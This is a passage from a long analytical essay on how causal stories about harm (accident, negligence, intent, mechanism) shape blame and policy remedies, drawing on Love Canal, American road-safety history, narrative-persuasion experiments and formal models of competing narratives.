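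Most of this list is hard to test. If the only sign that a story suited the national mood is that it succeeded, the mood can't explain its success. A researcher would have to measure the mood beforehand, for example with opinion polls. Prominence is easier to measure, since one can count newspaper mentions or invitations to testify. The condition about redistribution is the most interesting because it implies which stories should fail. The aftermath of Eastman's book fits it fairly well. Most American states passed workers' compensation laws in the following decade, which made employers pay for injuries regardless of who was at fault. But the laws also took away the worker's right to sue for more, and many large employers supported them.

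Stone singles out courts and science as the two institutions whose job is to settle questions of cause. Courts have the force of government behind them, and scientists have great authority on matters of fact, so each side in a dispute will try to get a verdict or a study in its favour.

Courts can also produce evidence that nobody else could get. Scientists had largely settled the medical question by 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Their research moved the disease out of the realm of accident, but it could not show what cigarette executives had known or when. In the 1990s, state governments sued the companies, and their lawyers used the power to demand documents to obtain millions of internal pages that showed deceit. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

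A reformer with statistics showing that a policy disadvantages one group could win under employment law but lose under the Constitution, which requires proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a company had broken employment law by requiring a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs, whether or not it had meant to discriminate. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection with the work. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a state law that put military veterans ahead of everyone else for government jobs. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, so the legislators could hardly have failed to foresee the effect on women. But because the challenge was brought under the Constitution, the Court required proof that they had chosen the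 policy "because of" that effect, and not merely "in spite of" it.

Scientific findings may also come too late to matter. In the most famous chapter of his book, Nader wrote that the rear suspension of the early Chevrolet Corvair made drivers lose control. Congress passed a national car safety law in 1966, the year after the book appeared. In 1972 the government published tests in which the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. The law stayed in force, which was reasonable because Nader's wider case for protecting people in a crash did not depend on one car.

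### The Narrative Policy Framework

Stone supports the theory with well-chosen examples, but these can't show how often a move works. Some American political scientists have tried to find out by measuring the parts of a policy story and testing their effects. Michael Jones and Mark McBeth named this approach the Narrative Policy Framework in a 2010 article subtitled "Clear Enough to Be Wrong?" In *The Portneuf School of Narrative*, McBeth credits Stone's *Policy Paradox* as one of the two most influential works in the framework's development. This influence is surprising because Stone is sceptical about neutral facts in politics, while the framework's users rely on counts and statistical tests.

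In the framework, a policy narrative has a stated problem and a moral, which is the policy its teller wants. Its characters are a victim who suffers harm, a villain responsible for it, and a hero who can put it right. It also has a causal mechanism, for which the framework uses Stone's four kinds of cause. Researchers use these elements to study how stories affect individuals and how groups use stories to win allies, and some hope to extend the work to whole institutions and cultures.

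The framework also describes strategies for making a conflict larger or smaller. A group that wants more supporters says that a few are benefiting at the expense of many. A group content with the status quo says that the benefits are widely shared and the costs fall on only a few. Others exaggerate the power of their opponents, a habit the framework calls the devil shift. *Narratives as tools for influencing policy change* (Crow and Jones, 2018) even offers such research to policy actors who want to construct better narratives.

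### The Montana bison experiment

In 2012 Adams used the framework in an experiment to test Stone's claim that an intentional story is more powerful than an inadvertent one. The experiment used a debate in Montana, where the state was considering whether to restore wild bison to public grassland in the east, where ranchers graze cattle. Commercial hunters had nearly wiped out the state's wild bison in the 1880s. The state had received more than 20,000 public comments. Shanahan, Adams and colleagues later published the experiment as a book chapter, "The Blame Game: Narrative Persuasiveness of the Intentional Causal Mechanism" (2014).

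About 780 undergraduates at Montana State University took part online. Each answered six questions about bison policy, read one of five texts chosen at random, and answered the questions again. Two texts argued for restoring bison and two argued against it. On each side, one text was supposed to give an inadvertent cause and the other an intentional one. The fifth text, the control, gave neutral information about bison.

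Adams divided the readers of each text by whether they had supported restoration beforehand, opposed it, or been in the middle. This gave six subgroups for the intentional stories and six for the inadvertent ones. Opinion moved significantly towards the story's side in five of the six intentional subgroups and two of the six inadvertent ones. None of the control subgroups moved significantly. The biggest shift was among supporters of restoration who read the intentional story against it, so the stories could affect people who had disagreed with them as well as people who already agreed.

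These results are weaker than they look because Adams used one-tailed tests, which test for a shift in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. That choice can be defended, since she expected each story to move readers towards its own side. But on the more usual two-tailed test, only three of the five intentional results would remain significant, and neither of the inadvertent ones would.

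Counting significant results is also a bad way to compare two kinds of story, because two almost identical results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Showing that intentional stories are more persuasive than inadvertent ones requires testing the difference between them, and Adams did not report such a test. Her regressions compare each kind of story only with the control, and show a significant effect for intentional stories but not for inadvertent ones.

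Adams's figures allow a rough comparison. Dividing each t-statistic by the square root of the subgroup's size gives the average shift in opinion, measured in standard deviations of the change within that subgroup. The table shows the results. A minus sign means readers moved away from the story's side, and an asterisk marks a shift that Adams found significant.

| Story's side | Readers' earlier view | Intentional story | Inadvertent story |
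|---|---|---|---|
| For restoration | Supported it | 0.21* | −0.06 |
| For restoration | In the middle | 0.28* | 0.24* |
| For restoration | Opposed it | 0.33* | 0.15 |
| Against restoration | Supported it | 0.46* | 0.23* |
| Against restoration | In the middle | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Against restoration | Opposed it | 0.26* | −0.05 |

The intentional story did better in every row, though no single gap is large enough to rule out chance. The six gaps average about a fifth of a standard deviation. If opinions varied about equally in all the subgroups, an average gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in seventy. So the intentional texts probably were more persuasive, even though Adams's tests don't establish it.

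It is much less clear that the kind of cause made the intentional stories more persuasive. All four stories begin by calling the near elimination of the bison "a tragic mistake", so the original harm is inadvertent in each. The intentional stories add a present-day villain. In the one for restoration, selfish ranchers spread misinformation to keep bison off public land. The inadvertent story on the same side has no villain. It compares bison to elephants and talks about the national heritage. The intentional story against restoration warns of broken fences and diseased cattle, while its inadvertent counterpart describes bison advocates as well-meaning. Students who read an intentional story therefore also read about an enemy, an accusation of dishonesty and often some extra practical arguments. A cleaner experiment would describe one harm in the same words each time and change only whether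 somebody meant to cause it.

Adams also thought that one result contradicted Stone. Supporters of restoration became less supportive after reading the story of inadvertent causes that argued against it. Adams suggested that they saw the slaughter of the bison as an old mistake whose consequences modern ranchers shouldn't have to bear. This explanation is plausible, and it would make inadvertence a better defence than Stone allows, but the result is one of those that aren't significant in a two-tailed test.

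The effects were small. Adams's regressions explain between 5.7 and 12.2 per cent of the variation in how much the students' opinions changed, even with their political ideology, knowledge of the subject and earlier views on bison included. The students gave both sets of answers in one sitting, so the study could not show whether the effects lasted.

### Blame and credit in Congress

A much larger study, *Blameocracy* (Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini, 2025), looks at causal claims that politicians chose to make. It searched 4.2 million tweets by members of the US Congress from 2012 to 2023 for causal rhetoric, its term for language that links something a political actor did, or might do, to an outcome. It counted such a tweet as blame if the tone was negative and as credit if it was positive. An insult with no outcome attached counted as neither.

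The researchers labelled 3,958 tweets by hand and used them to train a language model, which then classified the rest. The model's labels matched the human labels on 83 per cent of the tweets held back for checking. When human coders labelled the same 530 tweets, their labels matched about two-thirds of the time.

The categories are much coarser than Stone's. One tweet labelled as blame says that the Democrats' "terrible policies have wreaked havoc on this country". Its author might mean that the Democrats were foolish or malicious, and the label covers both. The definition also leaves out natural events and people outside politics. A senator who attributes high prices to a pandemic, or to greedy companies, is using one of the two best defences on Stone's list, but the study would count the tweet as neither blame nor credit. The study therefore measures accusations and boasts well, but misses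 much of what the accused say in reply.

Within those limits, causal claims were very common. Sixteen per cent of the tweets assigned blame and 20 per cent claimed credit. Together, these claims grew from about a fifth of all tweets at the start of the period to nearly half by the end. The increase also appeared among the same politicians tweeting on the same topics, so new members and new subjects cannot fully explain it.

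Politicians' tweets about the economy were 1.4 percentage points more likely to assign blame on days when the other party introduced an economic bill in their chamber. They were 1.8 points more likely to claim credit on days when the politician's own party introduced one. Bilotta and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive, because parties choose when to introduce bills, but they are what one would expect if Stone is right that people choose causal stories for their usefulness.

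To test whether blame attracts donations, the researchers matched the tweets to about 40 million campaign donations of under $1,000. They compared counties as well as months, because politicians may assign more blame when their supporters are already angry. Twitter spread early among people connected with a 2007 festival in Austin, Texas, so some counties had more Twitter users than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. If blame on Twitter attracts money, then in months when politicians assign more blame, they should raise more from the counties with more users than from other counties.

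When the share of blame in a politician's tweets rose by one standard deviation, donations from a county with average Twitter use rose by about 2.6 per cent. The same increase in credit raised them by about 0.5 per cent. Blame brought in new donors, whereas credit only led existing donors to give slightly more. Donors with more extreme political views gave more in response to blame, and moderates gave less.

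The researchers also compared representatives' tweets with 92,211 survey responses from before the 2020 House elections. In the week after a day when a representative tweeted only blame, support for that representative in the district was one percentage point higher, and the effect faded within two weeks. After days of only credit, support was 0.6 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The researchers present this as further evidence that blame works better than credit, but they make the same mistake as in the bison experiment. The two estimates differ by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The donations are much better evidence of a difference.

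The bison experiment left open whether people respond to the causal claim or just to the hostility. To help answer this, Bilotta and colleagues repeated their tests with tweets that were negative but linked nobody to an outcome, such as a tweet calling Joe Biden a liar. These tweets brought no increase in donations and no significant increase in support. An attack seems to work better when it blames someone for a harm. Tweets that assigned blame also spread further, making up 15 per cent of tweets but nearly 40 per cent of retweets in the part of the data with retweet counts.

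Finally, the researchers had another language model use standard macroeconomics to assess the causal claims in about 414,000 tweets that assigned blame or claimed credit for the economy. It found that about 10 per cent of the claims were supported as stated, 62 per cent needed minor qualifications and 28 per cent needed major ones. Among claims assigning blame, 44 per cent needed major qualifications, compared with 16 per cent of those claiming credit. A tweet has little room for qualifications, which makes the 10 per cent figure less surprising. Fewer than one claim in a hundred had no reasonable economic support. Most of these politicians named a cause that could have contributed to the outcome but spoke as if it were the only one.

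## How an accepted cause assigns responsibility and narrows the remedies

Stone's 1989 article lists four effects of an accepted causal story. The story can challenge or protect an existing social order. It identifies who must stop an activity, change how they do it, compensate the victims or face punishment. It gives some people authority as "fixers" of the problem. It can also create alliances among people who discover that the same party has harmed them.

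Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, shows all four. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical company buried about 21,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal there and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. A school and houses went up around it. In the 1970s chemicals seeped into basements, and families who had thought of miscarriages and sick children as private bad luck began to blame the waste. Neighbours with little else in common formed a homeowners' association and demanded that Hooker and the government pay. Health officials and environmental engineers took charge of the site. Under the old order, a company could usually expect its duty to end when it sold the land, but the Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980, can make companies pay to clean up waste they dumped legally decades earlier.

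A causal story also determines who counts as a victim, one of the effects Warnement lists from Stone's later edition. In August 1978 New York State first advised only pregnant women and children under two to leave Love Canal. It soon offered to buy the houses nearest the canal, but told families a few streets away that they were safe. Those families spent two years arguing that they were victims too. The medical evidence remained less clear than the political result. Later studies of the residents found more birth defects than expected but no overall rise in cancer.

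### Remedies that fit each kind of cause

Each of Stone's kinds of cause makes some remedies look sensible and others unfair or useless. The match is roughly as follows.

| Accepted cause | Remedies it favours | Remedies it makes look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Relief, insurance, early warning | Punishment, lawsuits |
| Inadvertent | Education, safety standards, inspection, damages for negligence | Long prison sentences |
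| Intentional | Punishment, bans, compensation from the wrongdoer | Leaflets, voluntary guidelines |
| Mechanical | Redesign, supervision of whoever sets the rules | Retraining the clerks who followed them |

If a flood is nobody's fault, there is nobody to deter, and it makes sense to share the cost. The US government has sold flood insurance since 1968 partly for this reason. But cheap insurance also makes it easier to build on a flood plain. After the next flood, people can reasonably ask who encouraged those houses, and the damage can look inadvertent, an unintended result of the insurance, rather than accidental.

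Inadvertence covers both ignorance and carelessness, which need different remedies. People who don't know about a danger may benefit from a warning label or education. A plant manager who skips an inspection despite knowing the danger already has that information, but might respond to an inspector or a lawsuit. Education is also useless against an intentional cause. Cigarette companies, for example, already knew what their product did.

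When people accept that a problem has a mechanical cause, the remedy is to change the instructions. In Australia's robodebt scheme, the benefits agency's computer was doing what officials had set it to do, so retraining staff would not have ended the scheme. The government had to abandon the calculation, and in 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. A royal commission then examined the ministers and senior officials behind the scheme. If everyone had accepted that the computer had malfunctioned, a software repair might have seemed enough.

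Once people accept that one party caused a problem, they often hold others less responsible than they should. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, which is about diseases linked to people's habits, argues that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided up. If two assassins independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have killed her, each is fully responsible for her death. But someone who accepts that diners eat carelessly may expect less of food companies, even though both could have contributed to the same heart attack.

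Governments sometimes choose remedies that don't fit the prevailing story. *Measles, Media and Memory* describes vaccination programmes that expanded while newspapers increasingly blamed individuals. The table shows which remedies are easy to justify, but a government with other reasons to act can choose different ones.

### Causing a harm and owing its remedy

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield distinguished causal from political responsibility in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drink-driving in the United States. Causal responsibility is a belief about what caused a problem, and political responsibility is the duty of some person or office to remedy it. Arguments about blame tend to conflate the two.

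Parties that did not cause a harm often pay to compensate for it. Hijackers caused the deaths of 11 September 2001, but American taxpayers funded the roughly $7 billion that a federal scheme paid to the injured and the families of the dead. Workers' compensation laws also separate the duty to pay from responsibility for causing the harm.

Gusfield observed that officials and researchers assumed drink-driving was a problem with drivers. They therefore considered ways to catch, punish or treat drivers. But someone who has been drinking in a bar also has a transport problem. Many American bars are hard to reach except by car, and local planning rules often require them to provide parking. A city could respond by running late buses. The driver would still be to blame for driving drunk, but the city would share responsibility for the remedy.

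Gusfield was also suspicious of the figures. Campaigners often said that alcohol was "involved" in half of all fatal crashes, which doesn't mean it caused half of them, because a drunk driver waiting at a red light can be hit by a sober one. To measure the effect of alcohol, a researcher has to compare drivers who crash with drivers who pass the same places at similar times without crashing. Robert Borkenstein and colleagues had done this in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in the early 1960s, and found that the risk of a crash rose steeply with the driver's blood alcohol level. So the drunk driver was a cause, but Gusfield's better point is that this did not settle which of the other causes a government should act on.

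Gusfield used "ownership" to mean the power to define a problem and have others accept the definition. In the nineteenth century, Protestant churches largely owned the problem of drinking and treated it as sin. Doctors and researchers later took over much of that ownership and treated heavy drinking as a disease. Stone's point about fixers implies that a profession that could be put in charge of a problem has a stake in what people think caused it.

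Philip Brickman and five other psychologists applied a similar distinction to people who need help. Their article *Models of Helping and Coping* (1982) separates responsibility for having a problem from responsibility for solving it, and defines four models by whether the person has both, either one, or neither.

| | Responsible for the solution | Not responsible for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsible for the problem** | Moral model: the person needs to try harder | Enlightenment model: the person needs discipline from others |
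| **Not responsible for the problem** | Compensatory model: the person needs resources or opportunities | Medical model: the person needs treatment |

On the moral model, a man who drinks too much is to blame for his drinking and should stop on his own. On the medical model, he has a disease and should accept treatment from people who understand it. Brickman and his colleagues put Alcoholics Anonymous under the enlightenment model, because members accept blame for their past drinking but believe they cannot stop without the group and a higher power. On the compensatory model, the man might be drinking because he lost his job, and he could recover through his own efforts if somebody helped him find another.

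Each model has a drawback. The moral model can leave people without help, and the medical model can make them dependent on it. The enlightenment model can lead them to rebuild their whole lives around the problem, while the compensatory model puts pressure on them to keep solving problems they didn't create. The psychologists still thought the compensatory model was the most promising, because it lets people ask for help without shame and decide how to use it.

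The scheme has one large gap when applied to politics. It covers only whether the sufferer is responsible for the solution. If the sufferer isn't, it doesn't distinguish between responsibility held by a doctor, an employer or the government.

People's judgements also separate blame from the duty to act. *The Food Warden* asked participants about a proposed biological sensor for spoiled meat. At first, they gave the shop that would sell the meat little responsibility for making sure things went well. After hearing a scenario in which children fell ill, most blamed the shop and not the sensor's developers. The study suggests that people looking back focus on the most direct cause, the bad meat, while people looking ahead focus on earlier causes, where action could do more to prevent harm. If that is right, an inquiry held just after a disaster is likely to make the wrong party responsible for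 the remedy. But this explanation is only a hypothesis, and knowing that children had been harmed may have affected participants' judgement in other ways.

### Stories about one person

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested whether television news affects how viewers assign both kinds of responsibility. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he called a report "episodic" if it showed a particular case, such as a homeless couple, and "thematic" if it covered a general trend, such as a rise in the poverty rate. American network news was mostly episodic. Between 1981 and 1986, 89 per cent of its reports on crime were episodic, as were 74 per cent of those on terrorism and about two-thirds of those on poverty.

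For the experiments, Iyengar paid local residents to watch a tape of ordinary news reports. The tapes were the same except for one report, which was episodic for some viewers and thematic for others. Afterwards, the viewers said in their own words what caused the problem and how to reduce it. Coders sorted the answers by whether the viewers held individuals or society responsible.

Viewers of thematic reports on poverty tended to hold society responsible, while viewers of episodic reports more often held poor people responsible. But viewers attributed unemployment to the economy whichever kind of report they saw. When the poor person on screen was white, viewers mostly held society responsible for poverty, but when the person was Black, they were more inclined to hold the individual responsible. The effect of an episodic report therefore depends on who appears in it, because viewers bring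 their prejudices to the person they see.

Later experiments had mixed results. Colleen Barry, Victoria Brescoll and Sarah Gollust (2013) found that describing an individual overweight child lowered support for policies to prevent childhood obesity, much as Iyengar would have predicted. Kimberly Gross (2008) had people read versions of a newspaper column against mandatory minimum prison sentences. The thematic version was more persuasive overall, but the version about one woman in prison aroused more sympathy, and readers who felt sympathy were more likely to agree with the column. In Denmark, Lene Aarøe (2011) found that episodic stories could be more persuasive than thematic ones when they aroused strong feelings.

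A story about one person may also increase private help without increasing support for public help. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read only about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, and those who read only statistics gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so adding statistics to the girl's story seems to have reduced donations.

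FrameWorks Institute's *The Case for Explanatory Stories* describes a survey experiment about Maria, a woman without dental insurance who could not afford treatment. Her story alone had no detectable effect on people's sense of collective responsibility. A longer version, which explained the systemic causes of her situation, made people see a clearer role for public policy. However, that version also named possible policies, so the effect may not have come from explaining the causes. The institute, which advises campaigners on how to tell such stories, gives no figures for this experiment.

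None of these experiments shows that a belief about the cause changes people's choice of remedy. Iyengar's reports affected viewers' answers about both cause and remedy, but a viewer might have chosen a remedy first and then given a cause that supported it. Bernard Weiner, Raymond Perry and Jamie Magnusson (1988) came closer by giving people different accounts of how someone got the same illness. People felt more pity for an AIDS patient, and were more willing to help, if they read that the infection came from a blood transfusion rather than from sexual promiscuity.

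### Three explanations for American road deaths

Americans have blamed road deaths on careless drivers, badly designed cars and drunk drivers. Each explanation led to new laws, and each was available long before it became popular.

In the early 1920s many city residents blamed the car itself. The historian Peter Norton describes a 1923 campaign in Cincinnati, where 42,000 people signed a petition to fit every car with a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. Over the next few decades safety organisations, many with support from the industry, concentrated on the careless driver, whom they called "the nut behind the wheel".

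States followed this diagnosis by adopting traffic codes, sending police to patrol the roads and paying for driving lessons in schools. By the mid-1950s every state required a driving licence. Police officers, driving instructors and, for road layout, highway engineers were responsible for fixing the problem, while manufacturers still decided how to build their cars.

Some researchers had meanwhile begun to ask why some people survive violent impacts. One was Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War. In 1942 he published a study of people who had lived through falls of between 50 and 150 feet, often because they landed on something that gave way. He concluded that a vehicle could be built to protect its occupants in the same way. Researchers later described a crash as two collisions. The car hits something, and then the driver hits the inside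 of the car, which at the time might mean a rigid steering column aimed at the chest.

The distinction changed what counted as a cause of death. A driver's mistake could explain why the car hit a tree without explaining why the driver died at 30 miles an hour. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a US senator, made this case to general readers in a 1959 magazine article, and Nader made it to many more in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. In March 1966 the president of General Motors apologised to a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. That year, in which nearly 51,000 people died on American roads, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a vote against it, and President Johnson signed it in September.

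The act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars, to protect people both from crashes caused by a car's design and from death or injury "in the event accidents do occur". Manufacturers also had to tell owners about safety defects. The first standards, most of which applied from January 1968, required features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact. Responsibility for fixing the problem also passed to new people. The first head of the federal safety agency was William Haddon, a doctor who studied injuries as an epidemiologist would study a disease.

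Haddon wanted to change the car even though he had helped to establish drunk driving as a cause of fatal crashes. In 1959 he and a colleague reported that about half the drivers killed in single-vehicle crashes in one New York county had been very drunk. He later argued that the most important cause of a harm need not be the best place to intervene, and gave the example of posting teacups. The sender wraps the cups instead of trying to reform everyone who might drop the parcel. Similarly, a collapsing steering column protects a driver whether drink, ice or a moment's inattention caused the crash.

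This is a strong objection to inferring remedies from causes. It shows that people can be wrong about which remedies are sensible, but it doesn't refute Stone, whose claim is about which remedies look sensible to them. It also explains how Congress could require manufacturers to provide a remedy without finding that they had caused most crashes, since they were in the best position to reduce the injuries.

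The new explanation of road deaths added remedies to the law without displacing those based on the older diagnosis. On the same day, Johnson signed the Highway Safety Act, which required states to run programmes in areas such as driver education, licensing and road design, or risk losing federal money.

Researchers also disputed whether the vehicle standards worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, so the standards saved some occupants but increased pedestrian deaths, with no overall gain. Deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2014, but this does not settle the question, because the rate had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 before there were any federal standards. Comparisons of similar cars with and without a particular safety feature are better evidence. Using such comparisons, the federal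 agency estimated in 2015 that safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Drivers may offset some of the benefit by driving less carefully, but Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found no significant evidence of this when states made people wear belts.

Drunk driving, the third explanation, was already a known problem. A 1968 federal report linked alcohol to about 25,000 road deaths a year, and in the 1970s the government paid for local projects to catch and treat drunk drivers. The projects aroused little public anger. Then, in May 1980, a drunk driver with previous convictions killed thirteen-year-old Cari Lightner in California. Her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers (MADD). The name identified drunk drivers as the people responsible and mothers as those who could speak for the victims. Bereaved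 families who had each seen their loss as an accident now shared a cause and an opponent, which is the alliance Stone describes.

States lengthened sentences, made it easier to suspend licences and set up more roadside checks. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. The higher drinking age fitted the story only loosely, since it also applied to young people who had never driven drunk or didn't drive at all. MADD changed the last word of its name from "Drivers" to "Driving" in 1984.

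The sociologist Craig Reinarman argued in 1988 that MADD succeeded partly because its story suited the politics of the Reagan years. MADD blamed individuals for their choices and asked relatively little of companies that made or sold alcohol. This fits Stone's condition that a successful story should not imply a radical redistribution of wealth or power, though imperfectly, because MADD also supported some limits on the sale of alcohol.

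Deaths in crashes involving a drunk driver fell from about 21,000 in 1982, or 48 per cent of all road deaths, to fewer than 10,000 in 2011, or 31 per cent. The harsher sentences probably account for only a small part of the decline. H. Laurence Ross, a sociologist who studied drink-driving crackdowns in several countries, found in 1982 that they often cut deaths at first, while drivers expected to be caught, but that the effect faded as drivers learned how unlikely that was. If so, more roadside checks should do more good than longer sentences, although an angry public may find longer sentences more satisfying.

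In 2021 Congress ordered the safety agency to require new cars to have technology that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The agency missed its November 2024 deadline. MADD, which was founded to hold drivers to account, had campaigned for the law. Its view of the cause had not changed, but it was now asking manufacturers to provide the remedy by redesigning the car.

### Remedies in search of a cause

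An advocate can also start with a remedy and then look for a problem or a cause to justify it. Kingdon wrote in 1984 that "advocacy of solutions often precedes the highlighting of problems". If he is right, the cause an advocate gives may explain very little about why the advocate wants the remedy.

In *How Solutions Chase Problems*, Béland and Howlett try to explain how this happens. They use Voss and Simons's term "instrument constituency" for a network of people united by loyalty to a particular policy tool. Its members may be academics, consultants, officials or businesses. Their loyalty to the tool distinguishes them from experts who agree about a problem and from party politicians who share an ideology.

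Béland and Howlett's best example is private pension accounts. In a traditional public pension, the government promises a fixed benefit. With a private account, workers save for themselves, and their benefits depend partly on investment returns. Economists were debating the idea in the 1970s, and Chile's military government adopted it in the early 1980s. José Piñera, the minister responsible, later promoted private accounts in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. The World Bank endorsed them in 1994, and adoptions increased rapidly. According to Béland and Howlett, advocates attached the accounts to worries about the cost of an ageing population, often with little regard for how a country's existing pensions were doing. Adoptions declined after the mid-2000s, and more so after the 2008 financial crisis, but committed experts and think tanks kept recommending the accounts.

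The other example is social insurance, in which workers and employers pay contributions and workers receive benefits when they need them. Germany introduced it under Bismarck, and reformers elsewhere took it up. In the United States, the American Association for Labor Legislation recommended it for both illness and unemployment. President Franklin Roosevelt supported it for old age, partly because he expected workers who had paid contributions to feel entitled to their benefits, which later politicians would then find hard to take away. This reason for choosing the remedy did not depend on why old people were poor.

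This evidence shows that such groups exist, but not how common they are, and Béland and Howlett say that they don't make a strict causal argument from their cases. Their suggestion that solutions may commonly precede problems needs more support than two cases chosen to illustrate it. Using one tool for several problems is also not a sign of bad faith. Illness and unemployment both stop a worker's wages, so someone who understood the causes of each might recommend insurance for both.

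Road safety is a clearer example of a remedy affecting the choice of cause. In 1984 the federal government ruled that new cars would need air bags or automatic seat belts, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear ordinary belts. Car companies, which had resisted air bags for years, paid for a campaign to get those laws passed. The ruling gave them good reason to say that people died because they didn't buckle up. This was a real cause, since only about one American in seven wore a belt at the time, but the companies chose it because it would help them avoid the federal requirement.

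### Telling the two directions apart

An advocate who recommended a remedy before mentioning the cause may have chosen the remedy first, but the order of public statements doesn't prove this. An engineer may have worked on air bags for years because she understood how people die in crashes, but explained this publicly only after a disaster made reporters interested.

A more revealing test is whether the remedy would address the stated cause. Private accounts do little by themselves to close a gap in public pension funding, because the government must keep paying current pensioners while workers put some of their contributions into the accounts. President George W. Bush, who proposed such accounts in 2005, conceded that they would not solve the funding problem on their own, so his main reason for wanting them must have been something else, such as a belief in private ownership. Similarly,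 oil companies arguing for offshore drilling blame high fuel costs on unreliable foreign suppliers, international conflict, taxes and market manipulation, according to Maricopa Community Colleges. More domestic oil might help with the foreign suppliers, but it would do nothing about taxes.

A remedy can survive even when the accepted cause turns out to be wrong. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, many suspected a bomb, and the government set up a commission that recommended tighter airport security. Investigators eventually concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. Warnement, citing the political scientist Thomas Birkland, notes that earlier crashes such as this one had left ideas "on the shelf", which helped the government to act quickly after the attacks of September 2001. That November Congress required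 airports to screen all checked bags for explosives. The attacks were more an opportunity for this measure than a reason for it, because the hijackers had not used a bomb in a checked bag. The measure may still have been sensible, since a bomb in a suitcase had destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988.

Experiments can test whether the cause people are given affects the remedies they support, and whether the remedy they are given affects what they believe about the problem. Weiner and his colleagues tested the first with illness, varying the cause that people read about and asking what should be done. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested the second in 2014. They had Americans read about climate change together with either a free-market remedy or government regulation, and then asked whether they accepted a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. Among Republicans, 55 per cent accepted it after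 reading about the free-market remedy and 22 per cent after reading about regulation. The sample was small, and the question was more about whether there is a problem than about its cause. Still, the remedy could not have altered the evidence for the forecast, so it must have affected how willing people were to believe it.

People probably reason both from causes to remedies and from remedies to causes, and the two depend on each other. An advocate who already has a remedy still has to name a cause, because the people she wants to persuade will ask whether the remedy fits it. If nobody reasoned from causes to remedies, the car companies would have gained nothing by talking about seat belts. It is still unknown how often the cause an advocate names is also the one that persuaded her. Finding out would require private records from before the campaign began, such as the internal documents that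 courts forced the cigarette companies to release, and few advocates let researchers see their files.

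## A formal model of competing causal stories

Economists have recently modeled part of Stone's theory mathematically. They treat a causal story as a claim about which things affect which, and calculate what someone who believed it would expect from each policy. The resulting predictions are precise enough to test, but the model leaves out much of what Stone wrote about.

### Stories as graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never loop back. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, give the example of a parent who hears that social media makes teenagers depressed. The parent's graph is:

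ban → social media use → depression

On this graph, a ban should help. But suppose, for the sake of argument, that depression makes teenagers use social media more, and not the other way round:

ban → social media use ← depression

A ban would now reduce social media use without making anyone less depressed. On either graph, depressed teenagers use social media more, so the parent could find the correlation she expected in the figures and still be wrong about the ban.

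*A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) uses graphs like these to represent political stories. It assumes that the public prefers hopeful stories, those that make a good result seem likely. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler, 2024) presents a model in which several social groups compete for power. It quotes Stone on pushing problems towards or away from intent, and says that the model's three main stories roughly match her remark.

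### True, denial and tribal stories

Everyone in the model wants the same outcome, such as good public services. The government chooses between two policies. One works with probability q, and the other always fails. In one version the policy that can work is high taxation, and in another it is a hawkish defence policy, so the model doesn't consistently favour the left or the right.

Politicians offer the public a platform, which combines a policy, a coalition of groups that would govern, and a story. The story is the set of variables to which its believers attribute the outcome. The available variables are the policy and, for each group, whether it is in power.

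The true story attributes the outcome to the policy, which is the only real cause in the model. A denial story attributes it to none of the variables, which implies that outside forces caused it. A tribal story attributes it to who is in power and ignores what they do. In an argument about inflation, someone might blame government spending, disruption to world trade, or the party in office. Eliaz and colleagues quote the economist Paul Krugman, who asked what voters who remember cheaper petrol under Donald Trump imagine he would be doing to keep it cheap.

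People in the model check their story against the historical record. Someone with a tribal story correctly measures how often things went well when a certain group was out of power, but wrongly assumes that keeping the group out caused the success.

A group's support for a platform is then:

support = believed chance of a good outcome × the group's liking for the policy

Liking covers the group's size, its values and the burden the policy would place on it. Eliaz and colleagues multiply the two mainly to keep the mathematics simple. They also justify this by arguing that if the effort of taking part in politics varies evenly from person to person, the number who do so will rise in proportion to the benefit they expect.

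Suppose there are three groups, and the effective policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Three platforms have taken turns in government over many years.

| Share of the time | Policy | Groups in power | Story | Believed chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The one that works | 1 | True | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | The one that fails | 2 and 3 | Denial | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | The one that fails | 1 and 3 | Tribal: things go well when group 2 is out | 0.57 |

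People who believe the true story look only at the years with the working policy and expect success with probability 0.8. People who believe the denial story see no reason to separate the years, so they expect the average success rate across all years, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

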